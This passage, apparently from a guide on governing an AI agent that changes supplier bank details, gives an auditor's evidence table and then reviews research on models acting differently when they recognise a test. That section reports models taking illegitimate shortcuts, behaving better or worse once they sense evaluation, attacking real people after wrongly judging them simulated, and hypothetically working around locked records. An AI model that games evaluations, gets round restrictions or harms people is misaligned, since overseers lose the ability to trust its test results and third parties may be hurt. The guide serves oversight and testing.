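An auditor needs more than a policy document to tell whether a company does these things. The table lists evidence for the supplier case. Its periods and numbers are examples, and each company would set its own.

| Item | Entry for the bank-detail change | Evidence an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Register | One model version, account AP-1, the path "change supplier bank details", status "live" | The register beside the accounting application's list of accounts |
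| Permitted and forbidden actions | May enter one number for the supplier in the case; may not approve, create suppliers or edit other records | Numbered rules, the software that enforces each one, and a log of a blocked attempt |
| Provider evidence | Injection and overreach results for this version when it works through a screen | The provider's report, with the company's notes on what it leaves out |
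| The company's own tests | 3,000 ordinary cases, a set of forged requests, and 20 blocked cases with five runs each | Saved records, a list of attempted actions, and the signed decision to go live |
| Accountable owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | Signed acceptance, the next review date, and proof that both can disable AP-1 |
| Monitoring | Stop at once on an attempt outside the case; stop after two wrong numbers in a day | Alerts, the time from each alert to the stop, and the results of test alerts |
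| Withdrawal | Clerk A takes over; clerks enter one case in twenty by hand | Staff rota, error rate of the hand-entered cases, and the last drill report |
| Provider contract | 60 days' notice of a version's withdrawal; notice of incidents within 72 hours; access to logs | The signed terms, and the notices the company has received |

Song advises starting with one consequential decision, a contract for it and roughly 8 to 20 test situations, and building a larger system only when experience justifies it. The bank-detail change is narrow enough to start with, but the company should run the larger acceptance test before the model enters real account numbers.

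### Why a model may behave differently in a test

Testing relies on the model behaving in deployment as it did in the test. This has become less safe to assume, because models increasingly recognise tests. Monitoring in deployment may not make up for this, because it is also becoming harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems monitorable appear to be weakening.

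Some evidence suggests that the newest models both recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in a test environment that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The results come from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

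In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's, Anthropic's own reviewers also linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, using tools that read its internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

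Testing can also make a model behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and wrong descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Perhaps a model that takes a locked supplier record for a test of persistence will look for a way around the lock, although it would have stopped in real use. A company therefore can't correct its test results by a fixed amount, because it doesn't know whether they make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

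Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model believed that nothing was real. A company that sees its model create a duplicate supplier during a test shouldn't excuse it just because the model had noticed the test.

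Test cases should look as much like real work as possible. An invoice for exactly 1,000 euros from a supplier called "Test Ltd" is recognisable as a test, while old requests in a full copy of the accounting system are harder to recognise. The company can also compare the model's behaviour in tests and in daily work, because locked records and slow forms occur in both. If, for example, the model stopped correctly at 98 of 100 locked records in the test but at only 41 of 50 (82 percent) in its first three months of work, the owner should withdraw it, even if the application blocked all nine attempts to continue.
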